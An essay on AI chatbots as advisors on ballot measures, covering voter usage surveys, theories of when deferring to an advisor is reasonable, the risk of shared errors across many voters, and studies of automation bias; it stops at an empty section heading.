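# AI systems as advisors on public votes: risks and safeguards

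## What voters ask AI systems, and what they used before

Voters now ask AI systems about elections and referendums. Some use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and others read the AI-written answer that a search engine shows above its links. They ask where to vote, what a proposal would change and sometimes how they should vote. In places such as California and Switzerland, people vote on ballot measures as well as candidates. Ballot measures are proposals, such as initiatives and referendum questions, that voters accept or reject directly.

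The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story from July, describes how Mia Taylor of Los Angeles sought advice on a ballot with dozens of local contests. She sent a photograph of the ballot to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asked whom to vote for. Claude declined. Taylor, who calls herself a liberal Democrat, then asked it to find links to well-regarded progressive groups and to help her with strategic options. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race and, for mayor, plainly recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Taylor had wondered how to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt, who then looked likely to reach the top two. Claude gave its advice after she had told it her politics, the kind of source she trusted and her aim.

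Her question was about candidates, like nearly all the exchanges reporters have described in detail. A voter deciding on a ballot measure is in a different position.

### Why ballot measures are harder than party contests

Taylor could say what she wanted in party terms because the politics of the people running for mayor were well known. A party label helps a voter who knows little else about a candidate, because it roughly predicts how the candidate will act on hundreds of questions. Ballot measures often have no such label. The voter reads a title and a summary in legal language and has to judge what the change in law would do.

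Some measures are so technical that they are puzzling. Ballotpedia's *California 2026 ballot propositions* (2026) lists an amendment that would apply to any initiative proposing a supermajority requirement, meaning a threshold higher than half the vote. The initiative would itself have to pass by the threshold it proposes. To judge the amendment, a voter has to imagine initiatives that nobody has written yet and guess whose plans the higher threshold would block.

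The Swiss initiative against "a Switzerland of 10 million", which failed on 14 June 2026 with 45.2% in favour, required voters to do even more forecasting. *VOX-Analyse Juni 2026* (2026), a post-vote survey by the research institute gfs.bern with funding from Switzerland's Federal Chancellery, describes its terms. The permanent population would have had to stay below 10 million until 2050. If it passed 9.5 million before then, the government and parliament would have had to take measures, especially on asylum and family reunification, and the government would have had to invoke or negotiate exceptions in treaties that add to population growth. If it passed 10 million, Switzerland would have had to terminate those treaties, including, after two years, its agreement with the EU on the free movement of persons. A package of other agreements with the EU would then have lapsed automatically. A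 voter who knew all these terms would still not have known whether the population would reach 9.5 million, what exceptions the EU would grant or what losing the treaties would cost.

Only 15% of the Swiss who voted on the initiative told gfs.bern that they had trouble understanding it. The figure was 20% for the other measure on the ballot, a change to the law on civilian service (the alternative to military service). Voters probably overstate their understanding a little in such surveys. When gfs.bern asked an open question about people's reasons, it classed the main reason of 11% of the initiative's supporters as plainly wrong or a mix-up.

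Party cues do not always vanish in public votes. Among Swiss parties, only the SVP and the EDU, both on the right, backed the population initiative, and 95% of SVP sympathisers voted for it, compared with 10% of those who lean towards the Social Democrats or the Greens. In California, the measure that redrew congressional districts to favour Democrats was close to a party contest. Most of its supporters wanted to counter President Trump's efforts to keep a Republican House, according to the AP poll of more than 4,000 voters in Daily Herald's *Why California voters approved a redistricting ballot measure*. Voters with such strong cues need an advisor less. The need should be greatest for technical measures with little press coverage. Chatbot use in candidate elections fits this pattern, as several voters said in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that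 they rely on chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage.

### Five kinds of request

People ask AI systems for quite different kinds of help with their ballots, and a system that handles one request well may handle another badly. The examples below are questions a Swiss voter could have asked about the population initiative.

| Kind of request | Example | What a good answer requires |
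|---|---|---|
| Voting logistics | By when must my postal vote arrive? | A current official fact for the voter's own district |
| Explanation of a measure | What happens if the population passes 9.5 million? | The legal text, and how it interacts with existing law |
| Arguments for and against | Why do the employers oppose it, and what do supporters reply? | A fair selection of claims from both camps |
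| Matching to the voter's views | I want lower rents but also the EU treaties. Which vote fits? | The voter's priorities, plus a forecast of the effects |
| Direct verdict | Should I vote Yes? | A judgement about which effects and values matter most |

Questions about voting logistics have settled answers. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), an American study, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers on typical examples: how to register, where the polling place is, when the primary takes place and how to vote by mail. Voters can check a deadline because the office that sets it also publishes it, but no office can confirm a forecast of what a measure will do. Even a basic explanation of the Swiss initiative has to address how likely the population was to reach the 10-million limit.

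Matching and verdicts are harder to separate in practice than in the table. Chris Johnson, a libertarian-minded Republican in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate in a primary was the most libertarian. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it resisted at first, then named one when he told it to go by the candidates' voting history. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT and reminded it that it had refused to discuss politics in an earlier conversation. In the exchange quoted by NPR, ChatGPT answered that it should not tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. It is coherent to refuse a verdict and still offer a match, but when a voter states firm criteria, the match produces a name that the voter can treat as a verdict.

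### Official guides and voting advice applications

Before chatbots, voters who wanted to understand a measure could read an official booklet. California's guide for November 2024 ran to 144 pages, with about four to five pages for each measure. It contained a neutral summary, an analysis of costs, arguments written by supporters and opponents, and the text of the proposed laws. The guide covered logistics, explanation and arguments, but voters had to do the matching and reach a verdict themselves.

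The Swiss federal booklet has a legal duty of balance and carries both the recommendation of the government and parliament (in June 2026, to reject the population initiative) and the case made by the initiative's sponsors. It is also the most widely used source. gfs.bern found that 85% of voters consulted it in June 2026, compared with 80% for newspaper articles, 73% for television programmes on the vote and 71% for online news sites. Those who used the booklet rated how heavily they used it at 6.6 on a scale from 1 to 10, the highest value for any source. The government's voting app reached 35% of voters. Social media reached 42%, up from 32% in a similarly busy vote in March 2024, the largest change in the figures that gfs.bern reports.

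Voter guides do not always reach so many readers. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, people with limited political knowledge are the least likely to use them, although guides can improve participation. Reading also takes time. Rikki Powers, a voter in Baltimore, told the Times that he had spent perhaps 20 hours researching his previous vote, but only one hour when he had Claude summarise the candidates and then checked some of its links. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues in The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint that AI has to be compared with the alternative, since most voters will never spend hours on research in a county clerk's office. For many people, the realistic alternative to asking an AI is to glance at a headline, rely on a friend's opinion or leave part of the ballot blank.

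To find a party or candidate that matched their views, voters could use a voting advice application, a questionnaire that compares their answers with the positions of parties or candidates by a published method. The Netherlands has two well-known ones, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), from AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities that studies algorithms in society, notes that many voters turn to them only days before an election. A ballot measure has only two possible answers and no manifesto, so such a questionnaire has little to compare. Voters on measures have mostly relied instead on the recommendations of parties, newspapers and interest groups. Claude's second answer to Taylor similarly referred her to voter guides.

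### Chatbots, AI summaries and voting assistants

All the newer tools use a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. It uses them to write an answer piece by piece, picking a likely continuation at each step. It can write a fluent paragraph about a measure even if the text it learned from did not contain the facts.

Most tools now add retrieval. The system first searches the web, or a fixed collection of documents, for relevant passages, and the model then uses them to write its answer. Retrieval lets the system answer questions about a measure that reached the ballot last month, but the quality of the answer is limited by the passages it finds and how well the model uses them.

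The tools differ in what they search and how voters encounter them. People use general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for everything from meal plans to tax questions, as well as for elections. Search engines show AI summaries above or instead of the list of links, so voters get them without choosing to open a chatbot, as States United points out. *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), published by the German state media regulator Medienanstalt NRW, describes how the user's active role shifts from picking sources in a list of links to asking follow-up questions when a chatbot picks the sources.

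Voting assistants are narrower, because their builders choose the sources in advance and limit the system to questions about the ballot. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher describe a chatbot that answers from California's official voter guide. During the November 2024 campaign, they randomly assigned people to either the chatbot or the ordinary digital guide, then quizzed them on one of three citizen-initiated measures. The Stanford team built its AI voter guide on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of American elections, and tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Such assistants compete with the official booklet as a source of explanation and arguments. They are still mostly research projects, and a voter filling out a ballot is far more likely to open ChatGPT.

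### How many people use AI for a voting decision

General use of chatbots is a poor guide to their use for voting. About half of American adults use chatbots and roughly one in four do so daily, according to a February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). About four in ten search for information with them. Fewer get news from them. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never did. There is a similar gap in Germany, where Medienanstalt NRW estimates that about 70% of people use chatbots but cites only 5% who use them as a source of news. The 70% figure is probably high because it comes from the screening for an online survey.

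AI summaries reach more people. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in the August survey, 77% of American adults said they see them at least sometimes, and 59% said often or extremely often, up from 45% a year before. Eddy cautions that part of the increase may come from people noticing the summaries more. The figures also don't measure how often election questions produce a summary. In February 2026, partway through States United's tests, Google began answering many election questions with only links, while spot checks on other topics still produced summaries.

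The best American figure on elections comes from a Pew survey of 5,273 people, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). In mid-October 2026, 8% of adults said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, a 2026 report by Fingerlakes1.com, gives the share as 11% among those under 50 and 4% among older people. Of the 427 respondents who used chatbots this way, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had heard elsewhere, 40% wanted information on voting logistics, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That last group is about 3% of all adults, and asking for such suggestions is a milder request than asking the chatbot to pick a candidate.

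The interviews ended more than two weeks before election day, so they miss anyone who turned to a chatbot at the last moment, and no post-midterm survey appears to have filled that gap. Other polls give higher numbers because their questions are broader or concern future use. caucusai (2026), in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, expected 15% of voters to seek information from chatbots that autumn. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves a large minority who do so at least occasionally. In the same poll, 63% were not comfortable using one to help decide on a candidate, so many people seem to accept chatbots for looking things up but not for advice.

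The Dutch evidence concerns advice directly, but it measures intention rather than use. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, AlgoSoc asked 1,220 people how likely they were to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. Ten percent said likely, 13% maybe and 77% unlikely. Among those aged 18 to 34, 17% said likely. AlgoSoc extrapolates to 1.8 million citizens, which seems to be a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children. A tenth of the roughly 13 million eligible voters would be 1.3 million. AlgoSoc also suspects that some respondents hid a habit they thought others would disapprove of. The figures may therefore be too low, but they could also be too high, because some people who plan to ask an AI tool never do.

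None of these figures is specific to ballot measures. Switzerland is the natural place to look for such data, because gfs.bern asks voters there after national votes how they informed themselves. Its table for June 2026 lists fifteen channels, including street posters and notices at work, but not chatbots or AI summaries, so it can't show how many voters used them.

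## Deference: when it is reasonable to follow advice on a vote

A voter defers to an advisor when she adopts its conclusion because the advisor gave it, without judging the reasons herself. Matsusaka (2025), an economist who studies direct democracy, gives the example of a measure titled "Forest Preservation Initiative", which may protect forests or may let the timber industry cut more trees. A voter who asks a chatbot about the measure may learn a fact, for instance that it bans logging on state land. She may also read an argument that the ban would push logging onto private land with weaker rules, find it convincing and vote No because of it. She defers only if she votes No because the chatbot recommended it, without judging whether the argument holds.

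The difference matters when the advisor turns out to be unreliable. A voter who was persuaded by the argument can re-examine it and may find that it still holds, but a voter who deferred has no argument to re-examine. The voter who learned of the logging ban also trusted the advisor, but she can check the text of the measure, and she still has to decide how much the ban matters to her.

Delegation goes further than deference because the voter hands over the choice before she knows what the advisor will choose. A voter comes close to delegating when she photographs her ballot, asks for a list of Yes and No votes, and copies the list without reviewing it. Deference can also be partial. A voter may accept a forecast that the ban would eliminate 2,000 jobs, then decide for herself whether protecting the forest is worth that loss.

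### The case for deferring

The argument that deference is rational has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Finding out what a measure would do takes time, and a single vote almost never decides the result.
2. Some advisors know far more than the voter about what the measure would do.
3. The voter can tell which of these advisors want what she wants.
4. By following one of them, she is more likely to vote as she would have voted if well informed, and with far less effort.

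The opening premise rests on rational ignorance, an idea that goes back to Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) use it to explain that voters need guidance because becoming informed takes much more time and effort than voting, and the benefit is uncertain. In a hypothetical case where a measure would save a household $10,000 and one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it, voting the right way is worth about one cent to that household, too little to justify reading a 144-page voter guide.

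The calculation changes if the voter cares about other people. A measure worth $100 to each of 10 million residents is worth $1 billion in total, so a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it is worth $1,000. Several evenings of reading would be reasonable for that amount. But this is only a reason to vote well, and if a good advisor leads her to the same vote in five minutes, she doesn't need to do the reading.

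Rational ignorance causes a more serious problem for the argument. A voter who gains a cent by studying the measure gains no more by studying her advisor's record, so the case for deference works only if voters can recognise good advisors with almost no effort. Matsusaka thinks they often can. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, has lawyers who can read the forest initiative, and a voter who cares about forests can follow its endorsement without having to understand the text. Voters in logging towns can follow the timber industry in the same way.

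### The 1988 insurance measures

The best-known evidence for this view is Lupia's *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), a study of five complicated car insurance initiatives on California's November 1988 ballot. Neither main party had supported any of them. The insurance industry alone spent $60 million in what was then the most expensive campaign in the state's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*. Proposition 103, backed by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, passed narrowly, and the other four failed.

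Lupia surveyed voters in Los Angeles as they left the polls. He asked four questions about which of the five propositions would introduce a given policy, such as no-fault insurance or discounts for good drivers, and used the answers to separate well-informed from poorly informed voters. He also asked whether voters knew the insurance industry's position, so he could check whether poorly informed voters who knew it voted like well-informed ones.

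When the correct answer was "no", his scoring gave points to voters who left the answer blank without ticking "don't know", so some people who skipped questions counted as well informed. The table therefore also shows the gaps under a scoring that adds a point for each correct choice, subtracts one for each wrong choice and ignores blanks. All figures are percentage-point differences between the votes of poorly informed people and those of well-informed people who knew the industry's position.

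| Proposition and sponsor | Knew industry's position | Did not know it | Knew it, rescored | Did not know it, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, trial lawyers | 0.5 | 27.8 | 8.4 | 31.5 |
| 101, a dissident insurer | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| 103, Ralph Nader | 0.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
| 104, insurance industry | 0.0 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| 106, insurance industry | 2.0 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

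With the original scoring, poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position were almost indistinguishable from well-informed ones. The gaps are larger after rescoring, but on all five measures they remain much smaller than the gaps for people who did not know the industry's position.

The cause of this result is harder to establish, because nobody assigned voters at random to learn the industry's position, and those who knew it may have differed in other ways, such as by following the campaign more closely. The study also covers only one city and one unusually expensive election. It uses well-informed voters as the standard, which assumes that they vote in line with what they want.

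Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, tested whether knowing facts about a measure, or an interest group's position on it, helps people vote in line with their preferences. In November 2008 they interviewed 1,002 voters at 13 polling places in San Diego about Proposition 7, which would have required utilities to get half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Early in the interview they asked whether people favoured much more renewable power even at higher rates. Later they asked how people had voted and where the utilities stood, and tested them on two facts about the measure. Overall, 26.4% had voted against their stated preference. People who knew the facts, or knew that the utilities were opposed, were no more likely to have voted in line with their preference than people who knew neither.

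Some of those mismatches may not have been mistakes, since a supporter of renewable energy could reasonably have thought Proposition 7 was badly written. Mismatches were also more common among those who favoured renewable power, 35.7% of whom voted No, than among those who did not, 12.5% of whom voted Yes. This fits the idea that unsure voters reject complicated measures as a precaution.

Later work also found that endorsements help less often than Lupia's result implies. Burnett and McCubbins (2013), in *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common Nor Wisdom*, surveyed voters on three measures in North Carolina and California. An endorsement had a significant effect in seven of 15 tests, and in those cases it could change the probability of a given vote by as much as 50%. *How Egalitarianism Undermines the Study of Voter Competence*, a blog reply to Lupia, adds that people from similar backgrounds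 hold systematically different policy views if some know more about politics than others. Those differences should be small if shortcuts regularly made up for missing knowledge. Following an advisor can clearly replace study in a heavily publicized campaign with a well-known industry on one side, but it is doubtful that it often does so on an ordinary measure.

### Can a voter recognise a good advisor?

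*The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004), a set of lecture slides on Lupia's work with Mathew McCubbins, sets out a model of when a voter should believe an advisor. The advisor tells her that a proposal is better or worse for her than the status quo, and may lie. The voter doesn't know whether the advisor has relevant knowledge (probability k) or wants the same outcome as she does (probability c). A knowledgeable advisor who shares her interests tells the truth, and one with opposed interests lies. An advisor without knowledge says whatever seems likely to serve its own side.

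In the simplest case, the voter starts out thinking that "better" and "worse" are equally likely. An ignorant advisor is then right half the time by luck, and a knowledgeable one is right exactly when it shares her interests. So:

probability that the advice is right = kc + (1 − k)/2 = ½ + k(c − ½)

If the probability c that an advisor shares the voter's interests is one half or less, the advice isn't worth following, however much the advisor knows. An advisor with a 90% chance of knowing the facts (k = 0.9) and a 60% chance of sharing her interests (c = 0.6) is right 59% of the time. If those two probabilities are swapped, the advisor is right 74% of the time. This is why an endorsement from a familiar interest group can be more useful than a neutral expert's opinion.

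The voter acts on her own estimates of k and c. If she overestimates them, the advisor persuades her without improving her vote. In laboratory experiments, Lupia and McCubbins had people predict coin tosses for money on the advice of another participant, whose knowledge and interests they set with hidden die rolls. A large enough penalty for lying, or a large enough chance that the experimenters would replace the advice with the truth, led people to follow the advice and predict well. Voters can also learn from what an advisor visibly spends. The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds spent over $11 million against a Californian tobacco tax in 2012, which was good evidence of how strongly it opposed the tax.

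A general-purpose chatbot is hard to place in this model. Voters can easily overestimate its knowledge, because it writes just as fluently when it lacks the facts. Its interests are even less clear. Unlike the Sierra Club and the timber industry, it has no stake in logging, but the company that trains it may have a stake in measures on taxes, energy or AI. An interest group's known slant is useful even to its opponents. A smoker can follow R.J. Reynolds's recommendation, and a cancer doctor can vote the opposite way. Voters can't use a chatbot this way unless they know which way it leans.

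Visible effort gives voters no reason to trust a chatbot's advice, because a chatbot can produce an answer almost effortlessly. Whether penalties for misleading advice help depends on the law. Checking is the most promising of the three safeguards, because a chatbot that links each claim to the text of the measure makes those claims easy to test. But voters have to use the links, and they face strong psychological pressure to accept a quick and confident answer without checking.

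### Knowing the effects and choosing between them

Lupia and McCubbins hold that a reasoned choice requires only "the ability to predict the consequences of actions", not full information (quoted in Newswise 1998). An advisor can help with that prediction, but it is much less clear that an advisor's expertise extends to which consequences a voter should want. A forester may know how many jobs a logging ban would eliminate and how many owls it would save, yet be no better than a millworker at deciding whether saving the owls justifies losing the jobs.

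This is a good argument for partial deference, in which the voter trusts the advisor's forecast of a measure's effects but decides for herself how much each effect matters. In practice, the advisor already does some of this weighing when it chooses which effects to mention. If it mentions jobs and leaves out owls, it has made part of the decision for her. She can reduce the problem by stating her priorities first and asking how the measure would affect each of them, although the advisor will still choose the evidence it presents on each one.

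David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being better at both tasks would still not give an advisor a right to rule. He calls the step from "you know better" to "you should be in charge" the expert/boss fallacy. In his view, political power needs a justification that all reasonable people subject to it could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are.

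Estlund's argument is about power over other people, and a voter who takes advice gives nobody power over her, because she can still ignore it. So his argument does not make deference wrong. It does rule out inferring from an AI system's superior knowledge that voters ought to obey it, or that its answer should replace their vote. The argument also becomes more relevant as more people defer to the same system. If a third of an electorate voted as one company's chatbot recommended, the people who trained it would have great influence on the law, though nobody had given it to them. Popular newspapers have long had such influence, but their readers can see the editorial and argue with it.

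Joseph Raz's account of authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is more favorable to deference. On his view, an authority is legitimate for someone if that person would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by judging those reasons directly. The directives should rest on those same reasons, and they replace the person's own weighing instead of being one more consideration in it. A drug dose is an easy case, because a patient who mixes a good doctor's instructions with his own guesses will do worse.

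An AI system that gave every voter the same recommendation would probably fail Raz's test, because a landlord and a tenant have different reasons to support rent control. Advice that starts from the voter's own stated priorities has a better chance of passing. Whether she does better by following it is an empirical question, and the answer may be yes for a technical bond measure and no for a measure on assisted dying. It is doubtful that a chatbot issues directives in Raz's sense, since it claims no right to be obeyed, but his test still works well for judging advice.

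Raz adds the condition that getting the decision right must matter more than making it oneself. Choosing a spouse fails this condition even if a matchmaker would choose better. One could say the same of voting, since self-government loses much of its point if citizens do not govern. But unlike a bad marriage, which mostly harms the couple, a bad law binds people who voted against it, and they have an interest in the voter getting it right by whatever honest means. Their interest seems to me to outweigh the value of deciding for oneself on technical measures, but not on moral questions. An official who consults an AI system is in a different position because she owes the public reasons that she herself can defend.

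### When many voters share one advisor

Advice that improves each voter's choice can still make the result of the vote worse. The explanation starts with Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If there is a correct answer, and each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of picking it, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the electorate grows.

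If 101 voters are each independently right with probability 0.6, an average of 60.6 vote correctly, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. A correct result needs 51 correct votes, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Now let 20 of them follow one advisor that is right 80% of the time, while the other 81 decide as before.

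- If the advisor is right, its followers supply 20 correct votes. The result needs 31 more from the other 81 voters, who supply 48.6 on average. Success is almost certain.
- If the advisor is wrong, all 51 correct votes have to come from those 81. They manage this only about a third of the time.

The majority is therefore right with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.34, or about 87%. The chance of a wrong result has risen from 2% to 13%, even though 20 voters have become more accurate and none less accurate, because all 20 are wrong whenever the advisor is wrong. If each of the 20 had a separate advisor, also right 80% of the time but with independent errors, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. A single shared advisor would have to be right about 97% of the time to restore the original 98%.

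In an electorate of millions, an advisor's mistake decides the vote once the share of voters who follow it passes a sharp threshold. If the other voters are right 60% of the time and a share f follows an advisor that is wrong, the share of correct votes is 0.6 × (1 − f), which exceeds one half only when f is below one sixth. If the other voters are right only 52% of the time, the threshold falls to just under 4%.

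The result reverses when voters can only guess. If all 101 guess, the majority is right half the time, but if 20 of them follow the same advisor instead, it is right about 79% of the time. A shared advisor is therefore most useful on obscure measures that voters don't understand, and the danger is greatest when voters' independent judgements are already fairly good.

Voters have never made up their minds independently. They follow parties, newspapers and neighbours, and most Swiss voters read the same official booklet. These sources, however, include opposing views. The Sierra Club and the timber industry give opposing advice, and the booklet prints both sides' arguments. Chatbots could be better or worse than this mix of sources. Their answers vary with the question and the user's stated views, so their errors differ from voter to voter. But if several systems misread the same clause because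 they retrieved the same bad web page, switching between them would not help.

One objection is that a ballot measure often has no correct answer, so it makes no sense to ask how often the majority finds the truth. On rent control, a landlord's No and a tenant's Yes may both be correct votes. Lupia offers a response with a definition of competence under which a voter chooses competently if she makes the same choice she would have made with more information. The correct result is then the one that a well-informed electorate would have produced.

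A few shared errors can change the outcome of a vote when many random errors would not. Suppose a well-informed electorate would vote Yes by 52 to 48. If a quarter of the voters on each side make random mistakes, Yes still wins by 51 to 49, because most of the mistakes cancel out. If instead a shared advisor misleads one in twenty of those who would have voted Yes, and none of the others, Yes gets 49.4% and loses.

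### Conditions for reasonable deference

These arguments suggest that a voter can reasonably defer to an AI system only if it is accurate on the kind of question she asks. It has to be right more often than she would be with the time and sources she would actually use. A good record on polling hours is weak evidence that the system will be right about the effects of a treaty clause. Audits can measure its accuracy on each kind of question. She also needs an easily checked sign of that accuracy other than fluent writing, such as published test results or links that support the claims beside them.

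The recommendation has to fit the voter's own priorities. Researchers can test this by giving a system a voter's stated views and comparing its advice with a published matching method. The voter should also be able to find out whether someone with a stake in the measure controls the answers. Across the electorate, errors must not mostly favor one side. Whether they do depends on how many voters use the same system and whether different systems make the same mistakes.

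Few voters will be able to confirm all of this for a given measure. They can still accept advice about its effects and weigh those effects themselves, or follow an interest group whose aims they know. They can also defer to the other voters by leaving the question blank, as about 12% of the San Diego sample did on Proposition 7.

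## Authority and speed: why answers are accepted unchecked

A chatbot earns authority on ballot questions when someone has tested it on many of them and published how often its answers were right. Weather services have this kind of authority because anyone can compare yesterday's forecast with today's weather. Few voters have seen such a record for the chatbot they use, yet many trust it. In a British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted language models at least somewhat on each of five subjects, including elections. Regular users trusted them more, either because good experiences build trust or because people who already trust chatbots use them more.

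Without a track record to go by, people judge an advisor by its apparent authority: fluent writing, a confident tone, precise figures and no apparent stake in the outcome. These signs are somewhat useful for judging a person, because someone who can explain a school bond fluently has usually spent time learning about school bonds. But a language model's fluency and precision are not evidence of knowledge. If a chatbot says the bond will cost each household $212 a year, the figure looks calculated, but the model may have produced it without doing any calculation.

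### Confidence without accuracy

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people can judge an answer from the way it reads. They showed 301 people answers from three language models, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, the right answer had the higher rating in about 60% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers were higher for the right answer in about 75% to 78% of pairs, but users don't normally see those probabilities.

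The team then varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and confidence level. The models tested, including GPT-3.5, are long outdated. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that alone does not help readers spot the remaining ones. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), an experiment with 1,364 people, also found that seeing a model's answer raised confidence more than accuracy.

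Chatbots also appeal to outside authorities. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. The chatbot's answer invoked research, experts, reports or some other authority in 31.9% of them and contained a web address in 1.33%. The true gap is probably smaller, because about a third of the phrases that their software counted as invoking authority did not do so, and the saved conversations had lost some of the links. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges. A user who types "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that made the claim, though many users may have checked elsewhere without mentioning it.

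On political questions, people probably accept a chatbot's answers more because it seems to have no stake in the outcome than because of its style. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment on conversations about economic misconceptions, found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. Voters who assume a chatbot is neutral have no reason to discount its claims as they would an interest group's.

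### What people do with wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A third worked alone. The others could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to ChatGPT solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident overall (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the advice was wrong.

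Participants who consulted ChatGPT followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates ChatGPT's influence, because the wrong answer was also the intuitive one, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong too. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

Voters can also leave a measure blank, so it matters whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the model they used nearly always got these wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 32% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined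 2%. The share of correct answers fell from 28% to 11%. Where the researchers measured confidence, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

Paying participants for accuracy helped only a little. Without payments, AI advice cut the share of questions they declined to answer from 35% to 1%. When they gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, the share fell from 41% to 8%. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do.

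The researchers chose questions that the model would fail, so these experiments can't show how often AI misleads people. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 answered many of the same questions correctly. People also care less about film trivia than about a vote. But if the effect carries over to obscure ballot measures, people who would have left the question blank will vote as a few widely used systems suggest, and more voters will make the same errors.

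Evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond puzzles and trivia to politics and medicine. PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* describes an experiment with 2,159 people in which ChatGPT's checks of political news made some participants trust true headlines less. Training does not fully protect people. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on a trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT advice with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult error-free advice.

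### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists studied unchecked reliance on computers long before chatbots, and their results seem to conflict. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of paying attention. In simulated flights with a usually reliable computer, people missed problems that the computer failed to flag. Some followed its wrong instructions even though other instruments contradicted them.

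Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had earlier reported what looks like the opposite, algorithm aversion. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, mistakes included, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

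People seem to trust a machine at first and lose that trust after seeing it make a mistake, which would reconcile these results. Participants saw the machine fail in the experiments on aversion but not in those on appreciation. In the simulated flights, the aid was nearly always right and people were busy with other tasks.

Voters rarely learn that the advice they followed was wrong. A water bond may take ten years to show its effects, and nobody knows what would have happened without it. In one experiment, Shaw and Nave told some participants after each puzzle whether they had been right, and paid them for correct answers. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Voters get neither the feedback nor the money, though the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

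Knowing the subject seems to help too. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students diagnosed ambiguous cases and then saw advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. They switched only about 15% of the time. But they had some training in the subject and had already committed to an answer. Voters who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar measure usually have no such training and haven't yet decided how to vote.

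### Speed asymmetry

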